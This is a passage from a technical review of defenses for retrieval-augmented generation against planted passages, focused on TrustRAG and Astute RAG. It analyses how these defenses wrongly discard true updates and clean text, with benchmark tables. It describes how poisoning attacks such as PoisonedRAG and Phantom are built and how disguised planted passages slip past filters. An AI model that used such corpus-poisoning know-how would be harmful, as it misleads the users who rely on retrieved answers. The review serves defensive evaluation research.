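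On these three benchmarks, therefore, a real update could hardly ever be among the 105 conflicts in which the documents counted as right. The answer would have to have changed back to an earlier one, or the answer key would have to happen to match the new answer too. (For BioASQ, this depends on how recent the sampled questions were.) So the 38% limit applies to correct documents about facts that were mostly stable, and the results set no limit for updates.

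Outdated answer keys are common enough to matter. *When Benchmarks Age* found that, among questions whose answers can change, 24% in NQ and 37% in TriviaQA had an outdated reference answer by July 2025. *Generate rather than Retrieve* examined a sample of 100 NQ questions and found that 13 had time-related problems of this sort.

Even with up-to-date answer keys, this test would have contained few questions whose answers had changed since the model was trained. Wang and colleagues released their first results about four months after the date of the Claude version they used. Training must have ended somewhat earlier than that date, but few answers to general-knowledge questions change within a year.

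Wang and colleagues set out to show that a model can recover from poor search results by consulting its memory, and none of this contradicts that. But tests can separate the two directions of error. *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) reran Astute RAG on small open models, with correct and misleading passages in separate tests. Tests can also separate changed facts from stable ones, as Zhang and Choi did in 2021 with an older retrieval system that had no defense. Given an up-to-date copy of Wikipedia, the system correctly answered 26.6% of the questions with stable answers, but only 11.5% of those whose answers had changed since 2018.

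## TrustRAG: how it filters documents, and what its tests covered

Unlike Astute RAG, which keeps conflicting accounts until the model chooses an answer, TrustRAG discards passages during filtering, so it can drop a true update before the model compares any answers. Zhou and colleagues designed it for heavy attacks, including those in which planted passages outnumber genuine ones. They released it in January 2025. The latest version of the paper, for a 2026 workshop on trustworthy AI agents, gives the same scores on clean documents as before and adds no test with changed facts.

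Like Astute RAG, TrustRAG needs no training. It has two stages, makes three calls to the model, and takes a little over twice as long as undefended RAG.

### Stage 1: removing passages that look alike

Like the clustering defense of Kim and colleagues, stage 1 looks for passages that resemble one another too closely. It does not use the model's memory.

TrustRAG turns each retrieved passage into a vector and splits the vectors into two groups with K-means, a standard clustering method. K-means picks two center points, assigns each passage to the nearer one, moves each center to the average of its group, and repeats until the groups stop changing. Zhou and colleagues chose two groups because they expect planted passages to form a tight group and clean passages to form a looser one.

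K-means produces two groups even when no documents have been planted, so a further check decides whether the documents in a group are similar enough to remove. The check uses the cosine similarity of the vectors, with a threshold of 0.85, and ROUGE-L, a measure of shared wording, with a threshold of 0.25. The latest version of the paper gives both thresholds but no exact rule for combining them.

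ROUGE-L depends on the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If LCS is the length of that sequence, and |X| and |Y| are the lengths of the two texts, then

R = LCS / |X|, P = LCS / |Y|, and ROUGE-L = (1 + β²)RP / (R + β²P).

With β = 1, this simplifies to 2 × LCS / (|X| + |Y|). For example, two genuine headlines might read "Ivo Lanner is the new chief executive of Tarnholt Ferries" and "Tarnholt Ferries named Ivo Lanner chief executive on Monday". They have ten and nine words, and their longest common subsequence is "Ivo Lanner chief executive", so the score is 8/19, or 0.42, which is well above the threshold.

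Whole articles share less wording than headlines do, but copies of one press release share far more. Stage 1 might therefore group several true reports of Lanner's appointment and delete them all, leaving only the old company profile. This is an inference from the design and would need testing.

In an experiment with planted passages, stage 1 removed at least 98% of those the retriever had returned when the attacker used the original method. When the attacker varied the style and reasoning of the passages, 57% of them survived on HotpotQA, 75% on NQ and 84% on MS-MARCO. Judging by these results, true reports by different writers may survive about as often as the varied passages, but near-copies of a press release probably would not.

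### Stage 2: consulting the model's memory

Next, the model writes one passage of fewer than 50 words from memory. As in Astute RAG, it has instructions to reply "I don't know" if it is uncertain.

The model then combines the memory passage with the retrieved passages left after stage 1. Unlike Astute RAG's prompt, the prompt for this step includes the instruction "Exclude irrelevant or conflicting documents, prioritizing the most consistent". In the Tarnholt example, the old profile and the memory passage both name Amsel, so the only report about Lanner is the conflicting document.

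The same prompt has the model exclude documents that give a specific answer without context. This describes many planted passages reasonably well, but it also fits a one-line notice on a company's website.

Zhou and colleagues call the last step self-assessment. The model receives the consolidated text, labeled as external information, together with the memory passage, and selects which information to rely on. The prompt includes a warning that the external information may not be trustworthy, but no such warning about the memory passage, which may be out of date. In the latest version, the model must base its answer on only one of the two sources.

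The model's memory therefore enters the process twice, and one of the printed examples shows how this can go wrong. The question is how many seasons the television series *The O.C.* has. Stage 1 removes two planted passages that give the answer as five. Of the three passages left, one mentions a catchphrase from the show and two are about pepper spray, which is also called "OC". The model generates a memory passage with the correct answer, four. Since none of the retrieved passages helps, the consolidated text is a word-for-word copy of the memory passage. The model then treats this copy as external information, judges it reliable because it agrees with the model's own knowledge, and answers four. An outdated memory would have passed this check just as easily, because the check compared the memory with a copy of itself.

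### If the San Jose Sharks had moved

In another printed example, the question is where the San Jose Sharks, an ice hockey team, play. The correct answer is an arena called the SAP Center. One planted passage gets through stage 1, with the claim that the Sharks have, surprisingly, started playing at Levi's Stadium, a football team's home. A genuine passage gives the SAP Center as their current home, and three others don't mention where they play now. The memory passage also names the SAP Center and adds its address and number of seats.

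When the model consolidates the passages, it drops the planted one, with the explanation that Levi's Stadium "is not the correct home stadium". It keeps the genuine passage, with a note that the passage agrees with the model's memory. It then gives the right answer, as Zhou and colleagues intended.

Suppose the Sharks really had moved to Levi's Stadium after the model's training ended, and a newspaper had reported it in the same words as the planted passage. The retrieved passages, the memory passage and the prompts would be the same as in the example. The experiments ran at a temperature of 0.01, which leaves hardly any randomness, so the model would almost certainly drop the true report and give the same answer as before.

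To be fair to TrustRAG, any method that reads only these passages would have the same difficulty.

After a real move, other outlets would also cover it, and somebody would update the older page. TrustRAG may still reject the change if there are only one or two reports, because the model may rely on its memory and the older page in stage 2, but stage 1 may treat many similar reports as an attack. The published tests don't establish whether any number of reports would avoid both problems.

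### Clean accuracy on three benchmarks

Zhou and colleagues tested TrustRAG on NQ, HotpotQA and MS-MARCO, normally with five retrieved passages per question. The scores are all whole percentages, which is consistent with 100 questions per benchmark, the number they used in their timing test. If so, each point is one question, and differences of a few points could easily be chance.

Each cell below gives clean accuracy in percent for No RAG, undefended RAG and TrustRAG, in that order.

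| Model | NQ | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70 / 71 / 82 | 38 / 71 / 74 | 75 / 79 / 85 |
| Mistral-Nemo 12B | 70 / 69 / 69 | 57 / 78 / 78 | 70 / 82 / 82 |
| GPT-4o | 76 / 76 / 84 | 64 / 82 / 84 | 80 / 81 / 89 |

TrustRAG never scores below undefended RAG in this table. With Llama on NQ and five planted passages per question, it cut the attack success rate from 98% to 2%. Zhou and colleagues conclude that it does not degrade performance on entirely clean documents. Their average accuracy figures support this, though an earlier draft of the paper reported 78% for GPT-4o with TrustRAG on HotpotQA, four points below undefended RAG.

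The NQ column is of very little use for detecting lost passages. Retrieval raises the score by one point for Llama, lowers it by one point for Mistral-Nemo, and doesn't change it for GPT-4o, so a defense could delete every passage with almost no effect on the score. HotpotQA looks like a better test because retrieval adds 18 to 33 points there.

The averages also give only a wide range for the answer false-rejection rate. With Llama on NQ, undefended RAG answered 71 questions correctly and TrustRAG missed 18. Undefended RAG could have answered anywhere from none to all of those 18 correctly, so the rate is between 0 and 25%. For Mistral-Nemo on NQ, the range is 0 to 45%. The upper ends are unlikely, but only a question-by-question comparison of the two systems could rule them out.

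That comparison would not cover update questions anyway, because the three benchmarks came out by 2019 and the three models in 2024. In the Sharks example, the honest passages mention nothing later than 2016. TrustRAG could reject every report of a recent change without lowering its score on these tests, because the collections contain no such reports.

### How much the memory passage contributes

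Zhou and colleagues tested which parts of TrustRAG matter by removing them one at a time, using Llama 3.1 8B. These are the results on clean documents, in percent.

| Configuration | NQ | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended RAG | 71 | 71 | 79 |
| Stage 1 only | 65 | 70 | 81 |
| Both stages, without the memory passage | 64 | 67 | 75 |
| Both stages, without self-assessment | 78 | 65 | 86 |
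| Stage 2 only | 81 | 73 | 86 |
| Full TrustRAG | 82 | 74 | 85 |

(The "stage 1 only" row comes from the main results. The ablation table has the HotpotQA and MS-MARCO figures the other way round, apparently by mistake.)

Without the memory passage, clean accuracy falls from 82% to 64% on NQ, from 74% to 67% on HotpotQA, and from 85% to 75% on MS-MARCO. These scores are 7, 4 and 4 points below undefended RAG. So for this model, filtering and consolidating documents lowered accuracy, and the memory passage more than made up for the loss.

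Stage 1 had a similar effect on the other models. Stage 1 alone lowered clean accuracy in seven of the nine combinations of model and benchmark, left it unchanged in one, and raised it in one. On average, accuracy fell by about 3 points. Adding stage 2 raised accuracy in every case, by 3 to 17 points.

This is good engineering if the aim is a higher average score on questions like these. But on questions whose answers don't change over time, the model can answer correctly from memory, which can hide the damage that filtering does.

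### Clean passages that stage 1 removed

An appendix table in the May 2025 version shows the share of clean passages that stage 1 keeps, which Zhou and colleagues call the clean retention rate. Subtracting this rate from 100% gives stage 1's passage false-rejection rate. The figures below are for collections with no planted passages. SimCSE, BERT and BGE are alternative models for turning passages into vectors, and TrustRAG uses SimCSE.

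| Method | NQ | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCSE | 85.0% | 81.8% | 70.6% |
| BERT | 74.2% | 76.2% | 70.4% |
| BGE | 87.6% | 81.0% | 66.8% |
| SimCSE, without the ROUGE-L check | 52.6% | 49.0% | 52.4% |

With SimCSE, stage 1 removed 15.0% of the clean passages on NQ, 18.2% on HotpotQA and 29.4% on MS-MARCO. These figures don't include any passages that the model excluded in stage 2, which the paper does not count. Si, Zhu and colleagues (2025) complain more generally in *SeCon-RAG* that existing defenses often filter aggressively and lose valuable information.

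The ROUGE-L check helps the filter keep clean passages. Without it, the filter discarded about half of them, as expected of a method that splits passages into two groups and discards one.

Stage 1 works on groups of passages, so these averages probably combine questions where it removed several passages with questions where it removed none. On MS-MARCO, it removed an average of 1.47 passages out of five, compared with 2.38 without the ROUGE-L check. If the groups it removes are about the same size in both cases, it removed a group on roughly 62% of the MS-MARCO questions. The same calculation gives about 32% for NQ and 36% for HotpotQA. These rough estimates suggest that when stage 1 removes anything, it tends to remove two or three passages together.

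MS-MARCO may fare worst because its clean passages look more alike. They come from web pages, which repeat one another more than the Wikipedia articles used in NQ and HotpotQA. If that is the reason, a collection of news reports would probably fare even worse.

Different thresholds would not have changed retention much. Zhou and colleagues tried ROUGE-L thresholds from 0.20 to 0.30 and cosine thresholds from 0.80 to 0.90, and the retention rate varied by no more than 1.8%. The retention table in the paper's latest version covers only NQ, so it no longer shows the 29.4% loss on MS-MARCO.

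The filter is least useful when the attacker plants a single passage. In that case, its F1 score for detecting planted passages with SimCSE was between 3.1 and 6.5 out of 100, and it removed 14% of the clean passages on NQ, 20% on HotpotQA and 28% on MS-MARCO. Zhou and colleagues say they want stage 1 to err on the side of keeping passages in this situation and leave the planted one for stage 2. But an operator still loses clean passages across all questions, including the great majority that nobody attacks.

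Running stage 2 alone gave almost the same clean accuracy as running both stages, so the final score does not reflect the loss of these passages. Some of them were surely irrelevant or repeated others, and the memory passage could make up for many of the rest.

### When nearly all the passages were planted

TrustRAG's accuracy changes little under attack, which Zhou and colleagues present as a sign of robustness. With Llama on NQ, its accuracy was 82% on clean documents and 83% at a poison rate of 100%, while undefended RAG fell from 71% to 2%. TrustRAG went from 85% to 87% on MS-MARCO and from 74% to 67% on HotpotQA.

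At a poison rate of 100%, the attacker plants five passages for a question and the system retrieves five, but the retriever may not return all the planted ones. In the main experiments, the planted passages were harder to retrieve because they did not begin with a copy of the question. They made up 98.6% of the retrieved passages on HotpotQA, but only 48.0% on NQ and 36.0% on MS-MARCO, which left an average of 2.6 clean passages per question on NQ and 3.2 on MS-MARCO. Accuracy stayed steady on those two benchmarks, but the clean passages may be part of the reason, so this does not prove that the model was answering from memory.

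Another experiment, with Mistral-Nemo, provides stronger though not conclusive evidence on this. The attacker restored the question to the start of each planted passage, and nearly every retrieved passage was then planted.

| Measure (Mistral-Nemo) | NQ | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved places filled by planted passages | 95.8% | 100% | 89.4% |
| Places still holding planted passages after stage 1 | 1.0% | 0% | 2.0% |
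| TrustRAG's accuracy under this attack | 66% | 76% | 85% |
| TrustRAG's accuracy on clean documents | 69% | 78% | 82% |
| No RAG baseline | 70% | 57% | 70% |

After stage 1 removed the planted passages, the model had almost no documents left, yet its accuracy was within three points of its accuracy on clean documents. A version of TrustRAG that rejected every clean passage would presumably score about the same, so even that failure would hardly have shown up in clean accuracy on these questions.

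On HotpotQA, accuracy under attack is 19 points above the No RAG baseline, even though the retriever returned no clean passages. Writing a passage before answering may bring out facts that the model misses when it answers directly, or longer outputs may be more likely to contain the reference answer somewhere. Either way, the No RAG baseline seems to understate what this system can answer without documents. Based on that baseline, up to 43% of the HotpotQA questions could reveal a lost passage, but the accuracy under attack suggests the figure is closer to 24%.

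One result suggests that TrustRAG does use clean documents. With Llama on NQ, its clean accuracy rose as Zhou and colleagues increased the number of retrieved passages from 5 to 20. If the system had used only what Llama learned in training, its accuracy would have stayed the same.

### Reddit posts with errors

Zhou and colleagues also used two datasets meant to be more realistic. One of them, RedditQA, comes from *To Trust or Not to Trust?* (2024) and pairs questions with Reddit posts that contain genuine factual mistakes. Without a defense, RAG answered 27.3% of the questions correctly and gave the misleading answer to 43.8%. With TrustRAG and Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy rose to 72.2% and the share of misleading answers fell to 11.9%.

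This is an impressive result, and it matters that people made the errors in ordinary writing. But when the passage is wrong, the right answer has to come from the model. *To Trust or Not to Trust?* formalizes this with two accuracies. Accₜ is accuracy when the passage is correct, which can reach 100%. Acc_f is accuracy when the passage is wrong, which cannot exceed the model's accuracy without any passage. The overall score is the average of the two.

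A hypothetical model that can answer 72% of the questions from memory would score 72% on both Accₜ and Acc_f if it ignored every passage, for an average of 72%. If it believed every passage, Accₜ would be 100% and Acc_f would be 0%, for an average of 50%. If it believed only the correct passages, Accₜ would be 100% and Acc_f would be 72%, for an average of 86%. On a test with only wrong passages, it would then score 72%, the same as if it ignored every passage. Zhou and colleagues report one accuracy figure for RedditQA, on posts they describe as containing errors, and no matching figure for correct posts.

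### Questions that memory cannot answer alone

The strongest evidence that TrustRAG can accept what documents say comes from RAMDocs. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* introduced this set of 500 questions about names that several people or things share. For example, a system asked when Michael Jordan was born should give 1963 for the basketball player and 1956 for the computer scientist. The average question has 2.2 valid answers and comes with 5.5 documents. About 3.8 of these support a valid answer, 0.6 support a false one, and the rest are irrelevant. The researchers made the false documents by replacing the correct name or date with a plausible wrong one. A response counts as correct only if it includes every valid answer and no false ones.

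| Accuracy on RAMDocs | No RAG | Undefended RAG | Astute RAG | TrustRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5.8% | 32.6% | 31.8% | 39.6% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 4.2% | 20.6% | 20.8% | not tested |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.5% | 25.0% | 13.0% | 37.6% |

(Zhou and colleagues print 13.8% for Astute RAG with GPT-4o mini.)

TrustRAG with Llama answered at least 169 more questions correctly than Llama did without documents, so it must have used a good deal of the retrieved information. It also beat undefended RAG by 7 points with Llama and by 12.6 with GPT-4o mini, which is a little surprising given the instruction to exclude conflicting documents. Perhaps the models correctly treated passages about two different Michael Jordans as compatible.

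Astute RAG did much worse with GPT-4o mini, cutting accuracy by almost half. The loss was larger on AmbigDocs, the dataset from which the researchers built RAMDocs. Its documents support different valid answers to the same question, with no false answers added. With GPT-4o mini, undefended RAG scored 51.5% there and Astute RAG scored 15.0%. With Llama, the scores were 54.2% and 46.8%. A knowledge-consistency defense can therefore lose many correct answers on clean documents when the model is weak enough and for certain kinds of questions.

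The researchers had adjusted Astute RAG's final prompt to request all the correct answers, so a prompt that allowed only one answer does not explain the result. A likelier explanation is that the model remembers a single valid answer, and the memory passage then adds support for that answer at the expense of the others. The experiment did not isolate the cause.

A related test is relevant to cases where only one document reports a change. The researchers took 200 questions with two valid answers each and supported one answer with a single document. As they increased the number of documents supporting the other answer from one to three, accuracy fell for both undefended RAG and Astute RAG, by up to 8% for undefended RAG. The systems tended to leave out the answer with less support, even though both were true. The test did not include TrustRAG.

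### Weak memory and outdated memory

The No RAG scores on RAMDocs are low mainly because models tend to give one valid answer when the scoring requires all of them. The models' memory is incomplete, but what it contains may be correct, which makes this an easier case than outdated memory.

| State of memory | Example | What the system should do with the true passage |
|---|---|---|
| Blank | A firm that the model never read about | Accept it, with no remembered answer to weigh against it |
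| Incomplete | The model knows of one Michael Jordan, and the passage is about the other | Add its answer to the remembered one |
| Outdated | The model remembers Amsel, and the passage names Lanner | Replace the remembered answer |

TrustRAG's results on RAMDocs show that it can handle an incomplete memory fairly well. When the memory is outdated, however, the true passage conflicts with it, and the consolidation prompt tells the model to exclude that passage. TrustRAG could therefore do well on the first two rows of the table and still answer "Amsel" every time.

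## How many true passages published defenses remove

TrustRAG's first stage removes between 1% and 100% of the clean passages it receives, depending on the documents. That range comes from two teams who tested the stage on a wider set of collections than its developers, Zhou and colleagues, did. Kumar and Sahaym compared it with other published filters on four subjects. In their May 2025 benchmark, Zhang and colleagues also scored the final answers from both TrustRAG and Astute RAG.

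### Twelve evaluations without a rate

In these papers, "false-positive rate" means the passage false-rejection rate. Kumar and Sahaym list 12 evaluations as lacking this rate at the operating point in use. Ten don't report it, and an eleventh gives only the designers' target rate. The twelfth is of the voting defense by Xiang and colleagues, which has no such rate because it never labels a passage as clean or planted.

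SeCon-RAG is one of the ten, although Si and colleagues criticize other defenses in that paper for losing valuable information. TrustRAG is another, though counting it is a little harsh because its retention table gives the same information in a different form. The survey does not include Astute RAG.

Eight evaluations report the rate at which a defense removes true passages. For AV-Filter, which uses how the model distributes its attention over the passages, the rates range from 5% to 45%.

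### Published filters on the same passages

To compare filters, Kumar and Sahaym built four collections of 21,000 to 34,000 documents each, covering general knowledge (from Natural Questions), medical abstracts, financial reports and legal contracts. Each collection had 100 questions, 40 for evaluation and 60 for training and setting thresholds. The retriever fetched ten passages per question, some genuine and some planted, and each defense kept or removed each one. Of the ten defenses, three are Kumar and Sahaym's own filter run at different thresholds, and seven are their re-implementations of published work.

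The table covers five of those seven, tested against the PoisonedRAG attack of Zou and colleagues. Each cell gives the percentage of clean passages removed, then the percentage of planted passages missed.

| Filter | General | Medical | Financial | Legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrustRAG, stage 1 | 14.9 / 0 | 1.4 / 0 | 66.5 / 0.9 | 14.7 / 0.4 |
| Clustering (Kim and colleagues) | 2.5 / 4.5 | 5.5 / 0 | 11.9 / 8.1 | 2.9 / 33.9 |
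| RAGuard | 6.5 / 19.1 | 11.5 / 0 | 10.4 / 14.6 | 10.8 / 7.8 |
| Contradiction filter | 45.8 / 93.5 | 18.5 / 100 | 53.2 / 96.1 | 50.7 / 79.3 |
| Perplexity filter | 0.5 / 100 | 0 / 6.2 | 0.5 / 100 | 0 / 55.1 |

TrustRAG removes almost every planted passage, but on the financial reports it also removes two thirds of the genuine ones. Kumar and Sahaym regard a result like that as blocking rather than detecting. Financial reports repeat the same phrases across years and companies, so their genuine passages are probably similar enough to trigger a filter that searches for resemblance. TrustRAG removes an average of 24.4% of genuine passages over the four collections, which isn't close to the figure for any of them.

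RAGuard, which tests for unusual wording and suspicious similarity to the question, removes a much steadier share of clean passages. Its thresholds are set on a sample of clean passages to flag up to about 10% of them, and in these tests it removed 9.8% on average. An operator who runs RAGuard therefore chooses roughly how much clean text to lose. TrustRAG uses fixed thresholds with no target rate, so its loss depends on the collection.

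The contradiction filter, modeled on a defense called ReliabilityRAG, keeps the largest set of passages that do not contradict one another. It did badly both at removing planted passages and at keeping genuine ones. When five planted passages make the same false claim, the largest consistent set may well be the attacker's, and the filter then removes the genuine passages because they contradict it. The filter doesn't use the model's memory, so defenses that don't check passages against memory can also remove true ones.

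The perplexity filter removes text to which a small language model assigns low probability. It removes almost no clean passages, but on two of the four collections it also misses every planted one.

These rates are rough because each collection supplied only 400 candidate passages, many of them planted, so each rate is probably based on about 200 clean passages or fewer. On the legal contracts, TrustRAG removed 8.8 percentage points more of the clean text than Kumar and Sahaym's own filter, and even that gap was within sampling error.

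Re-implementing a defense can also introduce errors. In an earlier draft, they reported that DRS, a filter that flags passages whose vectors are shifted in unusual directions, removed 94.5% of the clean medical passages. They had mistakenly calibrated their version on too few documents. After they corrected it, the figure was 3.5%.

They also checked the TrustRAG result by running the released code, unmodified, on Zou and colleagues' planted passages. Given five clean and five planted passages per question, it removed 99.6% of the planted ones and 12.2% of the clean ones (95% interval: 7.8% to 17.2%). The clean-passage figure is close to the 14.9% for their re-implementation and the 15.0% in Zhou and colleagues' table. It seems well established that stage 1 removes roughly one clean passage in seven or eight, at least on Natural Questions.

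### Rates measured during an attack

The released code behaved differently with only five passages per question. PoisonedRAG's planted passages ranked high enough to fill all five places on 86 of 100 questions, and TrustRAG passed the model no documents on 84 of the 100. Most of those empty contexts were correct, because no genuine passages had been retrieved.

Planted passages could still keep a true update from the user even after a defense removes them. For the Tarnholt question, five planted passages naming Weems would already have pushed the news about Lanner out of the top five results. Once TrustRAG removes them, the model has only its memory and gives the outdated answer "Amsel", which counts as a failed attack.

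False-positive rates mean little when few of the retrieved passages are clean. In Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, TrustRAG has a false-positive rate of 0% under the PoisonedRAG attack on HotpotQA, but every retrieved passage was planted, so it had no clean passages to remove. On SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions about Wikipedia articles, its reported rate is 12%. Only about 25 of the 500 retrieved passages were clean, however, and the other detection figures imply that TrustRAG removed most of them, perhaps all. The 12% is consistent with those figures if it is an average over questions that counts each question with no clean passages as zero.

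The amount of clean text a filter removes also depends on the kind of planted passage. The usual test sets contain cues, such as the copied question or an unusual length, that make detection look easier than it would be against a careful attacker. Kumar and Sahaym show this mainly for missed attacks, but their results suggest that tests with these cues also understate the loss of clean passages. In one experiment, they changed only the fact under attack in genuine passages, then swapped words until their own filter let the passages through. TrustRAG's stage 1 removed 48.7% of the clean text when tested against these disguised passages, compared with 19.8% against ordinary planted ones. For the clustering filter of Kim and colleagues, the share rose from 4.0% to 23.9%. This is probably because the disguised passages end up in the same group as genuine ones, and the filter removes the whole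 group.

A false-rejection rate measured with planted passages present depends partly on how the attacker wrote them. The rate measured on a clean collection applies to nearly all of a system's traffic.

### Right answers lost in the 2025 benchmark

Zhang and colleagues tested 13 attacks against seven defenses, including Astute RAG and TrustRAG, using GPT-4o mini and five retrieved passages per question. They report that on clean documents TrustRAG was often far less accurate than undefended RAG, and most of the drops exceeded 20%. They found in the logs that TrustRAG's first stage often removed all the retrieved passages, even when every one was benign.

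That comparison sets TrustRAG under attack against undefended RAG without an attack. The Phantom attack allows a more direct comparison because the retriever returned none of its planted passages on any dataset, so every defense received only clean text. These are the results for 100 questions per dataset. BoolQ questions are yes-or-no, so a model can get half of them right by guessing. "Voting" is the defense of Xiang and colleagues.

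| Dataset | Clean passages removed by TrustRAG | Undefended accuracy | Astute RAG | TrustRAG | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 26% | 99% | 95% | 82% | 84% |
| HotpotQA | 31% | 97% | 93% | 59% | 85% |
| MS-MARCO | 50% | 97% | 90% | 69% | 74% |
| BoolQ | 45% | 99% | 95% | 90% | 80% |
| SQuAD | 29% | 99% | 95% | 58% | 73% |

Undefended RAG scores so high because the team dropped any question to which it replied "I don't know". The high score makes it possible to calculate the answer false-rejection rate almost exactly. If undefended RAG gets u of 100 questions right and the defended system gets d right, the defense has lost at least u − d correct answers and at most 100 − d. The rate therefore lies between (u − d)/u and (100 − d)/u, which are nearly equal when u is close to 100.

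| Dataset | Answer false-rejection rate, Astute RAG | Answer false-rejection rate, TrustRAG |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 4–5% | 17–18% |
| HotpotQA | 4–7% | 39–42% |
| MS-MARCO | 7–10% | 29–32% |
| BoolQ | 4–5% | 9–10% |
| SQuAD | 4–5% | 41–42% |

(The benchmark's figures are averages of five runs, so these are approximate.)

This result is compatible with Zhou and colleagues' finding of no loss in clean accuracy. Their figures for Llama on Natural Questions allow an answer false-rejection rate of up to 25%, which includes the 17 to 18% found here. In their test, undefended RAG got 29 of 100 questions wrong, so TrustRAG could offset lost answers by correcting some of those. Here, there were almost no wrong answers to correct, so the losses show in the accuracy figures. The model here was also different, and smaller than the GPT-4o that Zhou and colleagues used, which may explain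 part of the gap.

The choice of questions also makes every defense look somewhat worse than it is. The questions were picked because one system answered them, and any other system will tend to do a little worse on them. Some of the four or five answers that Astute RAG lost could be ordinary variation. The questions also contained an extra trigger phrase, which the Phantom attack requires. Neither the selection nor the trigger phrase easily explains losses of 40%.

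The number of passages a defense removes is a poor predictor of how many answers it loses. TrustRAG removed half the clean passages on MS-MARCO and 29% on SQuAD, yet it lost more answers on SQuAD. The likely reason is that the model can make up for a missing passage only if it learned the answer in training.

### When TrustRAG removed everything

The same benchmark includes expanded versions of each collection. For the larger version, Zhang and colleagues had a language model write 30 extra passages per question, all supporting the correct answer, and put the question at the front of each passage. They tested whether plenty of correct text protects a system, and it did protect undefended RAG.

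TrustRAG removed all the added passages in the Phantom test, with a false-positive rate of 100% on every expanded collection. These passages were true, but they resembled one another and opened with the question, as do the passages PoisonedRAG plants. Few real collections contain 30 such passages on one point, though copies of the same press release from dozens of sites come fairly close.

TrustRAG has no documents left on the expanded collections, so its score there is roughly what GPT-4o mini can answer from memory. The questions are the same as before, so this score can be compared directly with the earlier ones.

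| Dataset | TrustRAG, original collection | TrustRAG, expanded (no passages left) | Astute RAG, expanded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 82% | 75% | 100% |
| HotpotQA | 59% | 55% | 100% |
| MS-MARCO | 69% | 70% | 96% |
| BoolQ | 90% | 87% | 92% |
| SQuAD | 58% | 49% | 99% |

On the original HotpotQA collection, TrustRAG's stage 1 kept 69% of the clean passages. Undefended RAG scored 97% with the full set, while TrustRAG scored 59%, only four points more than with no passages. Either stage 1 tended to remove the passages that held the answer, or it kept them and stage 2 didn't use them. The benchmark doesn't distinguish between these two explanations.

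The trigger phrase does not explain the result. In another failed attack on the expanded Natural Questions collection, the questions had no trigger phrase, and undefended RAG scored 97%, Astute RAG 98% and TrustRAG 72%.

These figures are the most favorable so far for Astute RAG. On SQuAD, GPT-4o mini apparently could not answer about 51 of the 100 questions from memory, going by TrustRAG's score without documents. Astute RAG got only five questions wrong on the original collection. Even if all five were among those 51, it took the documents' answer on at least 46 of them, or 90%. The same calculation gives at least 84% for HotpotQA, 80% for Natural Questions and 67% for MS-MARCO. So with this model, Astute RAG usually took an answer from a document when its memory had no answer or a wrong one. These limits are much tighter than Wang and colleagues' own results allowed. They still don't settle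 the Tarnholt case, in which old profiles that agree with memory outnumber the true report.

Because Astute RAG accepts most documents, it also accepts more false ones than a stricter defense would. Against the seven attacks on Natural Questions that try to force a particular wrong answer, it left attack success rates of 33 to 69%, compared with 51 to 97% for undefended RAG and 3 to 6% for TrustRAG. Zhang and colleagues see a basic trade-off here between security and usefulness. GPT-4o mini is an old model by now, though, and a newer one might manage the trade-off better.

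### When losing a passage costs nothing

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *CleanBase* that not every lost passage matters. Their defense cleans the whole collection before anyone asks a question. It links each document to its nearest neighbors by meaning, then keeps only the unusually strong links. The cutoff is μ + zσ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the similarity scores and z controls how strict the cutoff is. CleanBase treats any group of three or more documents that are all linked to one another as malicious and deletes the whole group. In one test on HotpotQA, this cut the success rate of the PoisonedRAG attack from 97% to 6%.

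Jin and colleagues say that when CleanBase deletes benign documents by mistake, the effect on the system is negligible because other documents contain the same information. They acknowledge that this holds only for collections with enough overlap. Ordinary test questions may never depend on the deleted documents, so a normal accuracy test could miss the harm. A stricter test would use questions whose answers are in the wrongly deleted documents. Jin and colleagues also report that defenses that filter passages anew for every question, such as TrustRAG, often stop too few attacks or make the system less useful.

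Redundant passages protect an answer less when a filter removes them in groups than when it removes them one at a time. Suppose a filter removes 15% of clean passages, and three retrieved reports say that Lanner now runs Tarnholt Ferries. If the filter treats each report independently, the chance of losing all three is 0.15³, or about 0.3%. If the three are near-copies that the filter either keeps or removes together, the chance is 15%. The passage false-rejection rate is 15% in both cases, but the risk of losing the answer is about 45 times greater in the second.

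| Reports of the change | Chance of losing all, removed independently | Chance of losing all, removed as a group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 15% |
| 2 | 2.25% | 15% |
| 3 | 0.34% | 15% |
| 5 | 0.008% | 15% |

TrustRAG's stage 1 and CleanBase both remove groups of similar passages, so they work more like the right-hand column. When CleanBase deletes a document, it always deletes at least two similar documents with it. The answer is still available if another document outside the group contains the same fact in different words. Well-covered subjects usually have such a document, but a change announced this morning may not if every outlet has copied the same press release.

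Redundancy also fails when only one passage has the answer. Zhang and colleagues found that most questions in Natural Questions had a single supporting passage among the five retrieved. That helps explain how TrustRAG could lose so many answers when it lost a quarter of the passages.

### Averages that contain no updates

All the question sets in the 2025 benchmark are several years older than GPT-4o mini, so they have the same problem with outdated answer keys as the original tests of Astute RAG and TrustRAG. The passages added to the expanded collections also support the old answers. Kumar and Sahaym planned a test with legitimate updates but cut it from the study, and they state that their work never separates planted passages from legitimate corrections.

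These false-rejection rates cover only filters that don't consult the model's memory, namely stage 1 of TrustRAG, the clustering filter and CleanBase. When TrustRAG's second stage excludes a true document because it conflicts with the model's memory, or Astute RAG gives one low confidence, the loss doesn't appear in any passage count and can be detected only in the model's answers.

Even a complete count of rejected passages would give little sign that a defense removes updates, because it counts an update the same as any other passage. Suppose one passage in every hundred reports a recent change. A defense that rejected all of those and nothing else would have a passage false-rejection rate of 1%, lower than that of almost any filter in Kumar and Sahaym's comparison. The answer rate can mislead in the same way. On a test with five update questions in every hundred, a defense that lost all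 five and kept every other answer would show a loss of about 5%, the same as Astute RAG shows on Natural Questions, BoolQ and SQuAD.

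## Building tests from facts that have changed

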